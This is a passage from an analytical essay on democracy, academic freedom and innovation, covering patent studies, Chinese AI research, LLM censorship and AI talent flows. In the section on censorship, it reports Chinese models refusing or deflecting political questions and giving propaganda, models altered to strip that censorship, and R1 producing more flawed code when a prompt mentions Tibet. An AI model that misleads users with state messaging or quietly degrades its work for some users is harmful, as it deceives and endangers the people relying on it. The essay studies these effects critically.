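Seo and Lee attribute some of the disagreement to methods. They argue that Gao and colleagues should have used a model designed for counts, which are whole numbers and never negative. They also object that Wang and colleagues include patent applications by foreigners. Companies often file in a country because they want to sell there, so a country with a large market can receive many applications even if its own residents invent little. National patent offices also have different standards, so Seo and Lee prefer patents granted by the American office, which applies the same standard to inventors from every country.

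In the study's estimates without fixed effects, democracies had about 47 percent more American patents than non-democracies with similar income, population, trade and research spending. Adding fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between countries, lowers the figure to 6 percent, so most of the apparent advantage of democracies comes from those differences. The reported standard error for the 6 percent estimate is only about one-seventeenth of that for the 47 percent estimate. This is suspicious, because fixed effects discard much of the evidence and should rarely make an estimate so much more precise.

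Yoon and colleagues studied how democracy might increase patenting. They measured democracy on a scale from −10 to 10 and press freedom with the Reporters Without Borders index. They estimate that a country moving from −6 to 6 would gain about 6 percent more patents through greater press freedom and almost none through more market-friendly institutions.

But the study also found that democracy had a negative effect apart from these two channels, and that this effect was larger than the gain through them. Overall, each additional point of democracy was associated with about 2.9 percent fewer patents. Over 12 points, that compounds to a loss of about 29 percent, with a margin of error from a 52 percent loss to a 5 percent gain. Few countries changed that much in 11 years, so this figure extrapolates beyond most of the data. Still, the study is better evidence for press freedom than for democracy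 as a whole.

The two studies that found no effect are not strong evidence against democracy either. Ahmed and colleagues followed their countries for only eight years, and political systems seldom change much in that time.

### Academic freedom and patents

The Academic Freedom Index made it possible to test academic freedom separately from democracy. Experts rate countries from 0 to 4 on each of five questions. A statistical model adjusts for how strict each expert is and combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1, with a range of uncertainty. When two countries' ranges overlap, it is uncertain which is freer. Between 2015 and 2025, the score fell substantially in 50 countries and rose in only 9.

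In *Academic freedom and innovation* (2024), Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues compared academic freedom scores with patents in 157 countries from 1900 to 2015, using fixed effects. When academic freedom was one standard deviation higher, countries had 41 percent more patent applications two years later. Their patents also received 29 percent more citations, after adjusting for the number of applications.

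The effect compounds, so a fall in freedom reduces patents by a smaller percentage than an equal rise increases them. If a rise of one standard deviation multiplies patents by 1.41, a fall of one standard deviation divides them by 1.41, leaving 71 percent. A fall of half a standard deviation divides them by the square root of 1.41, or about 1.19, which is a loss of about 16 percent.

One standard deviation is about 0.32 on the index's scale, judging by the range of scores in the study. According to T-invariant's *Academic Freedom is Eroding Even in Democracies* (2025), the American score fell from about 0.91 in 2014–2019 to 0.68 in 2024. That drop of about 0.7 standard deviations implies 22 percent fewer patents. The study's separate estimate for the 25 countries with the most patents implies a loss of 42 percent. Such a large loss within two years is hard to believe, since companies file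 most patents and many of their researchers have little to do with universities.

In *Less academic freedom leads to less innovation* (2023), the same economists estimated that a decade of declining academic freedom had reduced the number of patents worldwide by 4.0 to 6.7 percent, based on an average fall of 0.034 in countries' academic freedom scores. But a few countries file most of the world's patents, so the true loss would depend on where freedom fell.

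There are several reasons to doubt the 41 percent itself:

- **Wealth.** The main estimate does not adjust for income, population or migration. Doing so lowers it to about 32 percent, in a smaller sample.
- **Missing records.** The study counts countries with no recorded patents as having none. A country that becomes freer and starts sending its records abroad would therefore seem to have started inventing. Looking only at the years after 1980, when the records are better, gives 36 percent, so this is probably not the whole explanation.
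- **Foreign applications.** The study counts applications filed in each country, whoever made them. Seo and Lee's objection to Wang and colleagues therefore applies here too.
- **Timing.** The link is slightly stronger in the same year than it is four years later. Research usually takes years to produce a patent, so an immediate effect of 40 percent suggests that something else is also at work. The evidence on timing is weak, though, because scores change slowly and a country that is free this year was usually free several years ago.
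- **Expert judgement.** Experts score years as far back as 1900. Someone who knows that a country's science flourished in the 1920s may assume that its universities were free. The link also appears when Audretsch and colleagues use constitutional protection of academic freedom instead, which leaves less room for this bias, but a constitution can promise freedoms that the government ignores.

The estimates also differ greatly between groups of countries. In the 25 countries with the most patents, one standard deviation more academic freedom is associated with more than twice as many patent applications. Outside the top 75, it is associated with about 6 percent fewer. This fits Tang and Tang's theory that liberty matters more as a country approaches the technological frontier. But grouping countries by how much they patent selects for successful ones. The top group includes South Korea, which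 became freer and now files many patents, but would exclude a country that became equally free and invented little.

The study also cannot show which part of academic freedom matters, because all five parts of the index are linked to patents and to each other.

### Reverse causation and the choice of instruments

Inventive countries might become freer because they are successful, or the rule of law might encourage both freedom and invention. Audretsch and colleagues use instrumental variables to address these possibilities and get estimates of 37 to 61 percent.

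Two of these estimates use a country's past academic freedom as the instrument. Today's patents cannot have caused freedom five years ago, but countries that are inventive today were usually inventive then too, so their earlier inventiveness could have led to the freedom. Using past freedom also doesn't rule out a lasting third cause, such as improvements in the courts.

For the other two, they use past democracy. This works only if democracy affects patents solely through academic freedom. Yoon and colleagues' result on press freedom would violate that condition, and so would any benefit from secure property.

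Audretsch and colleagues accept that the condition may not hold, but defend it by citing Gao and colleagues, who found that democracy had no direct effect on patents. Yet if democracy raises academic freedom, and academic freedom raises patents, then democracy should raise patents too. Gao and colleagues could not have excluded this indirect effect by controlling for the academic freedom index, because they published in 2017 and the index first appeared in 2020. If democracy really has no overall effect on patents, either it does not raise them through academic freedom or it also reduces them in some other way, which would break the condition.

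One of the study's own checks shows how misleading such an instrument can be. When Audretsch and colleagues use past democracy to estimate the effect of protecting academic freedom in the constitution, the results imply that protection multiplies patent applications by 18 and citations by more than 1,000. Democracy changes much more than the wording of a constitution, but this method attributes the effects of all those changes to the wording. The main estimates are far less extreme, but they could be biased in the same way.

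### How both results could be true

One study can find no effect of democracy while another finds a large effect of academic freedom, and both can be right, because democracy and academic freedom do not always go together. Imperial Germany had much more academic freedom than democracy, and a new democracy may leave its universities under political control.

If becoming a democracy typically raises academic freedom by half a standard deviation, Audretsch and colleagues' main estimate implies that patents would rise by about 19 percent. A study with a margin of error of 30 percentage points would report no significant effect, even though the rise was real. Yoon and colleagues' figures suggest that democracy might also harm innovation somewhat, partly cancelling the gain.

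The studies also cover different periods and count different patents. Audretsch and colleagues include the first half of the twentieth century, when dictators took over some of the world's leading universities, while Gao and colleagues start in 1964.

### Scientific papers

Academic freedom should have a clearer effect on scientific papers than on patents, since academics write most papers. *Science at risk?* examined 17 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from 1981 to 2007. In fixed-effects models, more academic freedom was associated with more papers in science and engineering, and with papers in higher-ranked journals. In Social Science Space (2025), the researchers report a similar result for university autonomy and say that neither result depends on national wealth or government research spending. But the sample does not include China, and the data stop before much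 of its rise in science.

The newest study, Lott and Bornmann's *Is research performance related to academic freedom?* (2026), is less favourable. It examined whether China is an exception, and separated differences between countries from changes within them. The effect of academic freedom was 1.80 between countries but only 0.027 within them, and the second figure could be due to chance. Even the top of its margin of error, 0.061, is about one-thirtieth of the effect between countries.

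Free countries therefore do much better science, but a country's output does not noticeably change in the years after it becomes more or less free. One explanation is that freedom takes decades to build or ruin a scientific community. Waldinger's finding that damaged German departments still lagged in 1980 fits this, since a slow decline would barely show in annual figures. Another is that wealth or good government produces both freedom and science. Lott and Bornmann's results are compatible with either explanation, but they make it harder to believe that academic freedom has a large effect on patents within two years, when its effect on papers is so hard to find.

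Academic freedom could also help by making it easier to work with foreign scientists. Whetsell and Sidorova (2024), in *Academic Freedom and International Research Collaboration*, studied co-authorship among 166 countries between 1993 and 2022. Scientists in freer countries formed more links abroad, and countries with similar levels of freedom were more likely to work together. But academic freedom mattered significantly less in the most recent years.

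### What the Chinese exception refutes

China's already low academic freedom score fell by another 0.12 between 2011 and 2021. Audretsch and colleagues' main estimate implies that this fall alone should have reduced Chinese patent applications by about 12 percent, but applications rose sharply. In Seo and Lee's data, Chinese residents filed as many as 1,393,815 applications in a single year.

If those patents represent real inventions, China is a counterexample to the claim that a country needs a high level of academic freedom to become inventive. Freer countries could still be more inventive on average, just as smoking is harmful even though some heavy smokers live to 95. China might also have invented more with greater freedom, but nobody can observe that.

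However, the average is weak evidence about China. The study gives each country's yearly figures the same weight, whatever the country's size, so China supplies less than 1 percent of the data. The 41 percent effect is also small compared with the model's errors for individual countries. The published statistics suggest that its prediction of a country's patents in a given year is typically too high or too low by a factor of about four, even after allowing for that country's usual level.

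China may also be less of an exception than its patent count suggests. Chinese local governments subsidized patent applications for many years, which encouraged firms and universities to file for inventions of little value. In Seo and Lee's data, no country received more than 56,005 American patents in a year, about 4 percent of China's highest number of domestic applications. The comparison is rough because it sets granted patents against applications, and because many useful Chinese inventions never needed protection in America. Still, counting Chinese applications as equivalent to American patents greatly exaggerates Chinese invention.

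Correcting the inflated patent counts would probably strengthen the link between freedom and patents slightly, because inflated counts in an unfree country make freedom look less useful than it is. The subsidies weaken China as a counterexample more than they weaken the studies.

China's low score may also exaggerate how restricted its engineers and natural scientists are. "Decoding China's *academic freedom*" describes strong political limits on the social sciences, but considerable freedom and generous funding in the natural sciences. The index gives one score for the whole country, and on its question about research and teaching, a country that consistently interferes in only some disciplines gets just 1 out of 4.

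National totals count patents for furniture together with patents for microchips, so they cannot show how much freedom matters in the one field where two states are competing. A national score for the Soviet Union in 1949 would likewise have combined the banned geneticists with the protected bomb physicists. Even if the 41 percent were exact and applied to the field in question, a rival whose academic freedom was one standard deviation lower could make up the difference with 41 percent more researchers, provided that patents rise in proportion to the number of researchers.

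## Political control and AI research inside China

The most direct evidence on how political control affects AI research comes from China. It combines one-party rule with a large AI industry and keeps detailed records of what its police buy and what its software firms release. Some of this evidence suggests that repression has helped Chinese AI firms, but studies of Chinese universities mostly find that political control lowers research quality.

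### Police contracts and facial recognition

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) argue that autocracy and innovation can strengthen each other in facial recognition. The police buy the technology to control protest, and their contracts help its suppliers develop more software.

To test this, Beraja and colleagues searched a database of news reports and found 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020. They matched these with almost 3 million government contracts and with the software releases of 7,837 facial recognition firms. In the quarter after unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, the local police bought more facial recognition software and more high-resolution cameras. A local boom or some other factor might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather as an instrument, since some weather makes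 protests more likely, and got similar results.

The technology also seems to have helped the police limit unrest. Weather that usually leads to unrest had less effect where they had already bought a lot of facial recognition. A one-standard-deviation increase in these purchases weakened the effect by about a quarter, although the margin of error is wide.

Beraja and colleagues then followed each firm after its first police contract from a prefecture that had recently had more unrest than most. Two years later, the firms had released about 10 more products than expected, an increase of 49 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. The firms had not been growing unusually fast before they won the contracts.

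| Comparison | Extra products after two years | Of which commercial |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the police contract | 10.7 | 5.1 |
| Relative to firms with contracts from other public bodies in similarly restive places | 9.8 | 5.5 |
| The same, adjusted for firm size and contract value | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Chance could explain the figures in the last row. Beraja and colleagues object that this adjustment removes part of the effect they want to measure, because contracts help firms partly through money. When they use the weather to predict unrest, the adjusted estimates are about as large and statistically significant. So the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

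However, the gain may come mainly from having a big customer with useful data, rather than from repression. Police contracts that did not follow unrest increased commercial software by a similar or slightly smaller amount. Democracies have such customers too, and Beraja and colleagues mention DARPA, the American military research agency.

A facial recognition firm needs video of faces from many angles, and the Chinese police have far more of it than any company. A firm that trains an algorithm on police video can reuse the algorithm in a product for shops. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, compared police contracts in prefectures with many surveillance cameras to those in prefectures with few. Firms with the data-rich contracts released about two more commercial products over three years. Beraja (2022), in *Data, AI, and the State*, puts the increase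 at 20 percent of their earlier output.

Both studies count software releases, most of which are small improvements rather than breakthroughs. They also cover only facial recognition, so they would miss any harm to other fields that lost engineers to it. In Dizikes (2023), *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja says the results do not contradict the research linking democracy to growth. They show one way an autocracy can grow faster than it otherwise would.

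### Why language models are different

The same process is much less likely to help with language models, the technology behind chatbots. These models learn mainly from text and code, so police video is of little use for training them, and their main customers are businesses and the public.

Facial recognition helps a ruler watch citizens, but a chatbot answering their questions might tell them things that the censors have removed. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, an insecure ruler would welcome facial recognition and worry about chatbots.

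Censorship also affects the text that models learn from. Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* that information about protests, for example, is largely missing from Chinese websites. But Chinese developers can also train on foreign text. Any harm from poor Chinese text also extends beyond China, because foreign developers train on it too. A study described in Fortune (2026) found Chinese state-coordinated media in an open collection of training data. American models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media 3 to nearly 10 percent of the time.

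### Favouritism and steering in universities

*Social Ties and Favoritism in Chinese Science* (Fisman, Shi and colleagues, 2017) studied elections to the Chinese Academies of Sciences and Engineering from 2001 to 2013. Candidates who shared a hometown with a member of the relevant committee were 39 percent more likely to win. The whole advantage came from the final round, where members met in person. Winners with a hometown tie were half as likely as other winners to have written a paper with at least 100 citations.

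These elections affect who controls research money. Membership more than doubled a scientist's chance of becoming a university dean or president and brought the scientist's institution about $9.5 million more a year. One railway official took 47 million yuan in bribes and spent nearly half of it trying to buy membership. He lost by one vote, although he had never published in a peer-reviewed journal.

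Favouritism also occurs in democracies, though. Fisman and colleagues cite studies showing that connections help scientists in the United States, Spain and Italy. Favouritism can also be reduced without a change of government. The hometown advantage almost disappeared in 2007, when the academies raised the required majority from half to two-thirds and began publishing candidates' names.

Politics more clearly affects which topics researchers choose. In *Power and the Direction of Research*, Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou (2022) followed social science departments at 109 leading Chinese universities from 1990 to 2019. When a department got a new leader, its researchers quickly moved towards that leader's topics. Their work became more similar to the leader's by an amount equal to 81 percent of the usual similarity between two colleagues who do not write papers together. Communist Party secretaries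 had more influence than department heads, although few of the secretaries were leading scholars. Citations fell when a weaker researcher replaced a stronger one as leader, and rose when the opposite happened.

Acemoglu and colleagues found no such effect in Singapore, where universities follow British and American models. Singapore also scores poorly for academic freedom, so the difference may depend more on how much power university leaders have than on national politics.

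The Party restricts social scientists more than engineers, so the effect in computer science may be smaller. Han, Liu and colleagues interviewed 40 Chinese researchers in science and engineering, who generally complained of too much control from above, but interviews cannot show how much the research suffered. Some evidence also suggests that the best universities are less affected. *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia* found that economists published 0.7 more articles a year after becoming deans, by coauthoring with colleagues at their own university, and that this increase was smaller at top universities.

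Studies of universities are also a poor guide to what companies can do. In September 2022, Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that few AI breakthroughs were coming from Chinese universities or companies. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Pan and Xu say matched the most advanced American models.

### The campaign against technology companies

Companies have also clashed with the government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. Days later the authorities halted the initial public offering of his finance company, Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history. Ma disappeared from public view for about three months, and Beraja and colleagues say the authorities had detained him. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, and the campaign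 spread to other industries, including ride-hailing and private tutoring.

This kind of insecurity should discourage people from founding or funding companies. Its effect on AI research is hard to isolate, because American restrictions on chip sales and a slowdown in the Chinese economy soon followed. Alibaba itself later developed Qwen, one of the best-known Chinese families of language models. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government that needs AI to stay in power has a reason to protect the property of the people who make it. That incentive would protect firms only while they stayed useful and loyal.

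### Whether censorship makes models less capable

China's 2023 rules for public chatbots require models to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovakia-based research institute CEIAS, describes the assessment. A company submits 2,000 questions covering political and other risks. For at least 90 percent of them, the model must either refuse to answer or stay within approved limits. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the harmless questions. The company must also keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords.

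Chinese models refuse to answer questions about Chinese politics more often than other models do. Pan and Xu put 145 such questions to nine models. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 and 60 percent of the time, and the other five less than 3 percent. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so weaker technology in the Chinese models cannot explain all of it.

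Counting refusals also misses some of the censorship. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that Chinese models deflected political requests, for instance by sending the user to official channels, 23 percent of the time in Chinese and 2 percent of the time in English.

The effect extends to other countries' politics. CEIAS asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about 37 countries and territories. On sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave official Chinese messages instead of an answer in about a third of cases, and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter. All four models gave clear answers about food, geography, history and most economic and technical subjects. Taiwan was an exception, since even a question about its cuisine could prompt a statement that it belongs to China. CEIAS ran each question only once in each language and used another AI model to score the answers,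 so the exact rates are uncertain.

For a technology race, it matters more whether censorship also makes models worse at mathematics, programming or science. Most of the evidence suggests that it does so only slightly, if at all:

- **Knowledge.** *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning contained sensitive facts that its final answers left out. The model had learned the facts despite the censorship.
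- **Removing censorship.** Other developers have altered R1 so that it answers political questions. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that these versions can still reason and score about as well on standard tests.
- **Differences between models.** Alibaba's QwQ-32B performed about as well as R1, but *R1dacted* (2025) found that it clearly refused only 13 of 10,030 sensitive prompts. Censorship and ability can therefore vary separately.
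- **Newer models.** On a ten-question test about Taiwan in Chinese, R1 scored 0 and the older, less capable DeepSeek Chat scored 5, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek's model became better at reasoning while its answers on Taiwan became more restricted.

The comparison between QwQ-32B and R1 is weaker than it looks, because a model that rarely refuses may still follow the Party line. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that a Qwen model gave propaganda in 94 percent of its answers to political questions in Chinese. The altered versions of R1 are not conclusive either, because removing censorship after training might not repair any damage it did during training. A better test would be to train the same model twice, once with the political restrictions and once without.

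There is also some evidence that the damage can spread beyond answers to political questions. CEIAS reports that the security company CrowdStrike found serious flaws in about 19 percent of the code R1 wrote. Mentioning a politically sensitive subject, such as saying the code was for use in Tibet, raised this rate by up to half, even though the programming task itself was not political. *Six misconceptions about large language models* also notes that R1 may stop reasoning step by step when a sensitive question appears within a longer prompt. These failures would matter to a customer in Tibet or a foreign ministry, but they seem too rare to hold back AI research as a whole.

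### Limits on travel and exports

China also restricts the movement of AI researchers. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were telling leading researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, out of fear that they might reveal secrets or that the American government might detain them. The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither shows how many people the limits affect.

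Travel limits may keep experts from leaving or sharing what they know. The limits also make it harder to learn from colleagues abroad, and Polanyi thought researchers pass on some skills only in person. Such limits probably hinder Chinese researchers less than they hindered Soviet mathematicians, because researchers in China can still read foreign AI papers online within hours of release.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to run a restricted model on computers abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. According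 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

The exemption covers what laboratories have already released. A new open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, might still need a licence if it used a listed technology. The effect would then depend largely on how readily officials granted licences. Under strict controls, Chinese laboratories would lose some of the foreign users who find faults in their models and build on them. American rivals would also find it harder to copy Chinese advances, so the controls could harm science in general while protecting a Chinese lead.

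### How much freedom AI laboratories have

Chinese AI laboratories have more freedom than the country's low academic freedom score suggests. Many depend on private money. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early research. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu compete for staff and customers, so a researcher whose idea one company rejects can try another. The laboratories also publish a lot. DeepSeek released R1's weights with a paper explaining how it trained the model. The 2023 rules apply to services for the public, so a laboratory does not need approval for each experiment.

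Chinese AI therefore has two components of liberal institutions to a considerable degree: several independent funders, and the freedom to choose technical questions and publish the results. It lacks secure property, and researchers cannot safely criticise the government. The success of its laboratories is evidence that technical work can flourish without elections or a free press, but not that it can flourish without any liberal freedoms.

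AI research in China looks much more like Soviet physics, which Stalin largely spared because he needed a bomb, than like Soviet genetics. China's leaders want advanced AI, and failure is easy to see because programs can be run, proofs can be checked, and anyone can compare a Chinese model with a foreign one. A Chinese Lysenko would find it hard to blame a bad model on the weather or saboteurs. The Party also has no rival theory of machine learning that it wants researchers to accept.

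Soviet computing may be an even closer match. The Soviet state promoted computers while limiting their uses, much as China promotes language models while restricting their output on politics. China's restrictions seem narrower so far, and its companies have many more civilian customers.

This protection could still end. Chatbots answer citizens' questions, so China's leaders have more reason to fear them than Stalin had to fear nuclear physics. Soviet geneticists also had generous state support before the government turned against them.

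## Where AI researchers train and work

In the 1930s, scientists who fled Germany strengthened the countries that took them in. Many people expect AI researchers to keep moving to open societies. Testing this requires separating the stock of researchers (how many work in a country) from the flow (how many arrive or leave each year). The United States could still have thousands of Chinese AI researchers long after new ones stopped coming.

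### Counting authors at NeurIPS

Most of the evidence is career data on researchers with papers at the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most selective conferences in AI. The think tank MacroPolo has used this approach in its Global AI Talent Tracker since 2020. For the 2019 conference, it randomly sampled 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers and looked up the careers of all 675 authors. For 2022, it did the same with 186 papers and 867 authors, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points, according to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*. The tracker treats the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin, so a Chinese citizen who went to college in California counts as American.

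MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China continued the series with the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*. The study covers more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| Authors working in the United States | 59% | 42% | 34.2% |
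| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | 40.6% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

China therefore overtook the United States as a workplace for these researchers between 2022 and 2025.

The 2022 figures are uncertain because the original tracker and the new study give different American shares. The table uses the tracker's figure, as reported in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). The new study puts the American share at 46.4 percent and China's at 27.1 percent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. The reason for the difference is unclear. MacroPolo recorded both where each author worked and where the employer had its headquarters, so an employee of the Chinese company Tencent in the United States could count for either country. Switching between these definitions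 would change the shares, as would leaving out authors with incomplete career histories. Chance can't explain the difference if both figures come from the same 867 people.

China's share rose by about 13 percentage points after 2022 in both versions. The American share fell by 12 points in one version and 8 in the other.

### How far to trust the 2025 count

For its 2025 sample, Carnegie used career histories that researchers report themselves on OpenReview, the website where they submit papers, and kept only the complete ones (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). The sample was not random, and if researchers in one country fill in their profiles more carefully, the study overcounts them.

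The Economist avoided this problem by taking a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37 percent of authors worked for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. China's lead is slightly smaller than the one Carnegie found.

A larger problem is that NeurIPS data cover only researchers who publish. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion, while many leading Americans work in secretive company laboratories. Google was the top institution in the 2022 ranking, and Peking University was top in 2025. Some of the American decline may therefore reflect companies publishing less rather than researchers leaving.

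The United States also did better at the very top in 2022. Among researchers whose papers the conference chose for oral presentation, roughly the top 2 percent of the field, MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that far more worked in the United States than in any other country.

The American share fell while the number of researchers grew. The 2019 sample had 3.9 authors per paper, which implies about 5,500 authors at the whole conference, and the 2022 sample implies about 12,500. Applying the shares in the table gives these rough totals:

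| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All authors | 5,500 | 12,500 | 25,700 |
| Working in the United States | 3,200 | 5,200 | 8,800 |
| Working in China | 600 | 3,500 | 10,400 |

The earlier totals are probably a little too high, because they count people with several papers more than once. Even so, the United States had well over twice as many NeurIPS authors in 2025 as in 2019. It lost its lead because China's number grew about 17-fold.

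Broader counts depend on who qualifies as an AI researcher. The data company Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses data from another company, Zeki, which counts 220,520 AI "authors and inventors" in the United States. Because the definitions differ so much, only comparisons within one dataset are much use, and Zeki's dataset leaves out China.

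### Why the American stock shrinks slowly

Sheehan and Zhuang went back to the 2019 sample, which included 100 Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 had gone elsewhere. The study classifies institutions by headquarters, so someone who moved to an American company's office abroad would count as having stayed.

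If 87 percent stayed over the six years and the same fraction of those remaining left each year, the annual loss was about 2.3 percent (0.977^6 ≈ 0.87). Because the sample has only 100 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.9 percent.

At a departure rate of 2.3 percent a year, the number of Chinese researchers in the United States would take 30 years to halve even if nobody new arrived. The table starts with a hypothetical 1,000 researchers and compares 100 arrivals a year with an 80 percent drop, to 20 a year, and with no arrivals.

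| Years later | 100 arrivals a year | 20 arrivals a year | No arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,370 | 990 | 890 |
| 10 | 1,700 | 970 | 790 |
| 20 | 2,250 | 950 | 630 |

Five years after arrivals drop by 80 percent, the country has only 1 percent fewer researchers than before, so the total barely shows the loss. But the country has 28 percent fewer researchers than it would have had without the drop, and the gap keeps growing.

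When a field grows quickly, a country whose number of researchers stays the same has a shrinking share of the total. The number of NeurIPS authors roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a country with the same number of authors in both years would have lost about half its share.

The loss rate may not stay at 2.3 percent. The people in the 2019 sample had already chosen to build careers in America, and by 2025, 40 of them were professors there. Newer graduates have less reason to stay. The rate also gives every departure equal weight, but a country that keeps 87 percent of its researchers can still lose someone who starts a major rival. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who went to China, graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015, took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh and returned to China, where he founded Moonshot AI in 2023. Moonshot has raised more than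 a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models.

### Fewer arrivals

The AI Index reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, including an 80 percent fall in the last year. However, the underlying data measure net flow (arrivals minus departures), which can fall much faster than arrivals. For example, if 500 people arrive and 370 leave in one year, and 450 arrive and 424 leave the next, arrivals fall by 10 percent while net flow falls by 80 percent, from 130 to 26.

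The American net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. These appear to be monthly averages, so the yearly gain would be about 3,900 in 2022 and 310 in 2025. Even the 2022 gain was less than 2 percent of the 220,520 people Zeki identifies in the United States.

Zeki's data leave out researchers in China, so they are poor evidence about movement between China and the United States. They also cannot support the AI Index's statement that the United States has more AI talent than any other country.

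Much of the fall may come from India, which is a democracy. The online edition of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) reports that India's large net outflow has shrunk sharply in recent years. If more Indian researchers are staying at home, fewer are arriving in the United States, without any closed society gaining them. Among the other countries, Saudi Arabia and Denmark had small net gains in 2025 while Canada and Germany had small net losses, so researchers show no clear pattern of moving towards or away from freer countries.

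In 2019, 56 percent of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors were at American institutions. By 2025, that share had fallen to an estimated 21 percent. The estimate combines Carnegie's shares with The Economist's report that about 35 percent of authors at American institutions had a first degree from China. The number of Chinese-trained authors in the United States still rose, from roughly 900 to 3,100, because the conference had grown so much.

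Carnegie found that Chinese-trained researchers made up a larger part of the American AI workforce than in 2022, even though more of them were staying in China. This happened because a smaller fraction of a much larger group went to America. The smaller fraction is consistent with the finding by Flynn and colleagues that ethnically Chinese students became less likely to start American doctorates after 2016.

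### Researchers trained in China

China has caught up mainly by training its own researchers and keeping them. Multiplying each country's share of first degrees by the fraction of those graduates who stayed shows how differently the two countries get their researchers:

| 2025 | Share of authors with first degrees from there | Fraction of these who work there | Home-trained authors working there, as a share of all authors | All authors working there |
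|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 57% | 69% | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 13% | 89% | 12% | 34% |

About 97 percent of the NeurIPS authors in China earned their first degree there. In the United States, only about a third of the authors earned theirs in the country.

China's share of authors rose by about 13 points after 2022. By the same arithmetic, roughly half of that rise came from more Chinese graduates among the authors, and the other half from more of those graduates staying in China.

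DeepSeek developed its models with many researchers trained entirely in China. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers, up to the V4 model of April 2026. Of the 271 whose careers it could trace, 145 (53.5 percent) had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. The share for all 356 is between 41 and 65 percent, depending on the careers of the other 85.

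Experience abroad may be more common among DeepSeek's most important researchers. In the Hoover study, only 10 of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had spent their whole careers in China. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to R1 had a foreign degree. Both findings can be true because people can work or visit abroad without earning a degree there.

The study also found that 70.3 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is not a return rate for Chinese researchers in general, because people who write papers for a Chinese company are likely to live in China, and researchers who stayed in America to work for Google would not be in the data.

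DeepSeek's success counts against a strong version of the argument for open societies, which is that a closed country can compete only by sending its students to free universities. But DeepSeek's researchers learned from foreign papers, so their success does not show that China could have done as well in isolation.

### Returning scientists

More Chinese scientists are also going home. The Economist found that 12 percent of Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees had returned by 2019, and 28 percent by 2025.

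There is more evidence on the effect of returnees in other sciences. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) describes a study of leading journals in chemistry, physics and the life sciences. The number of scientists returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. More than half of the nearly 10,000 who returned over the period came from the United States.

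After scientists in China wrote their first paper with a returnee, their work became more influential, as measured by a citation-based score. The score rose by 8 percent in the year of the joint paper and was about 15 percent higher three years later. The study compared people who already had foreign co-authors, so working with someone abroad for the first time does not by itself explain the gain. But returnees may choose partners whose careers are already advancing quickly.

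The study also links each additional returnee to a 17 percent gain among local scientists who never worked with one. This exceeds the gain among the returnees' own co-authors, which suggests that returnees also choose institutions that were improving anyway.

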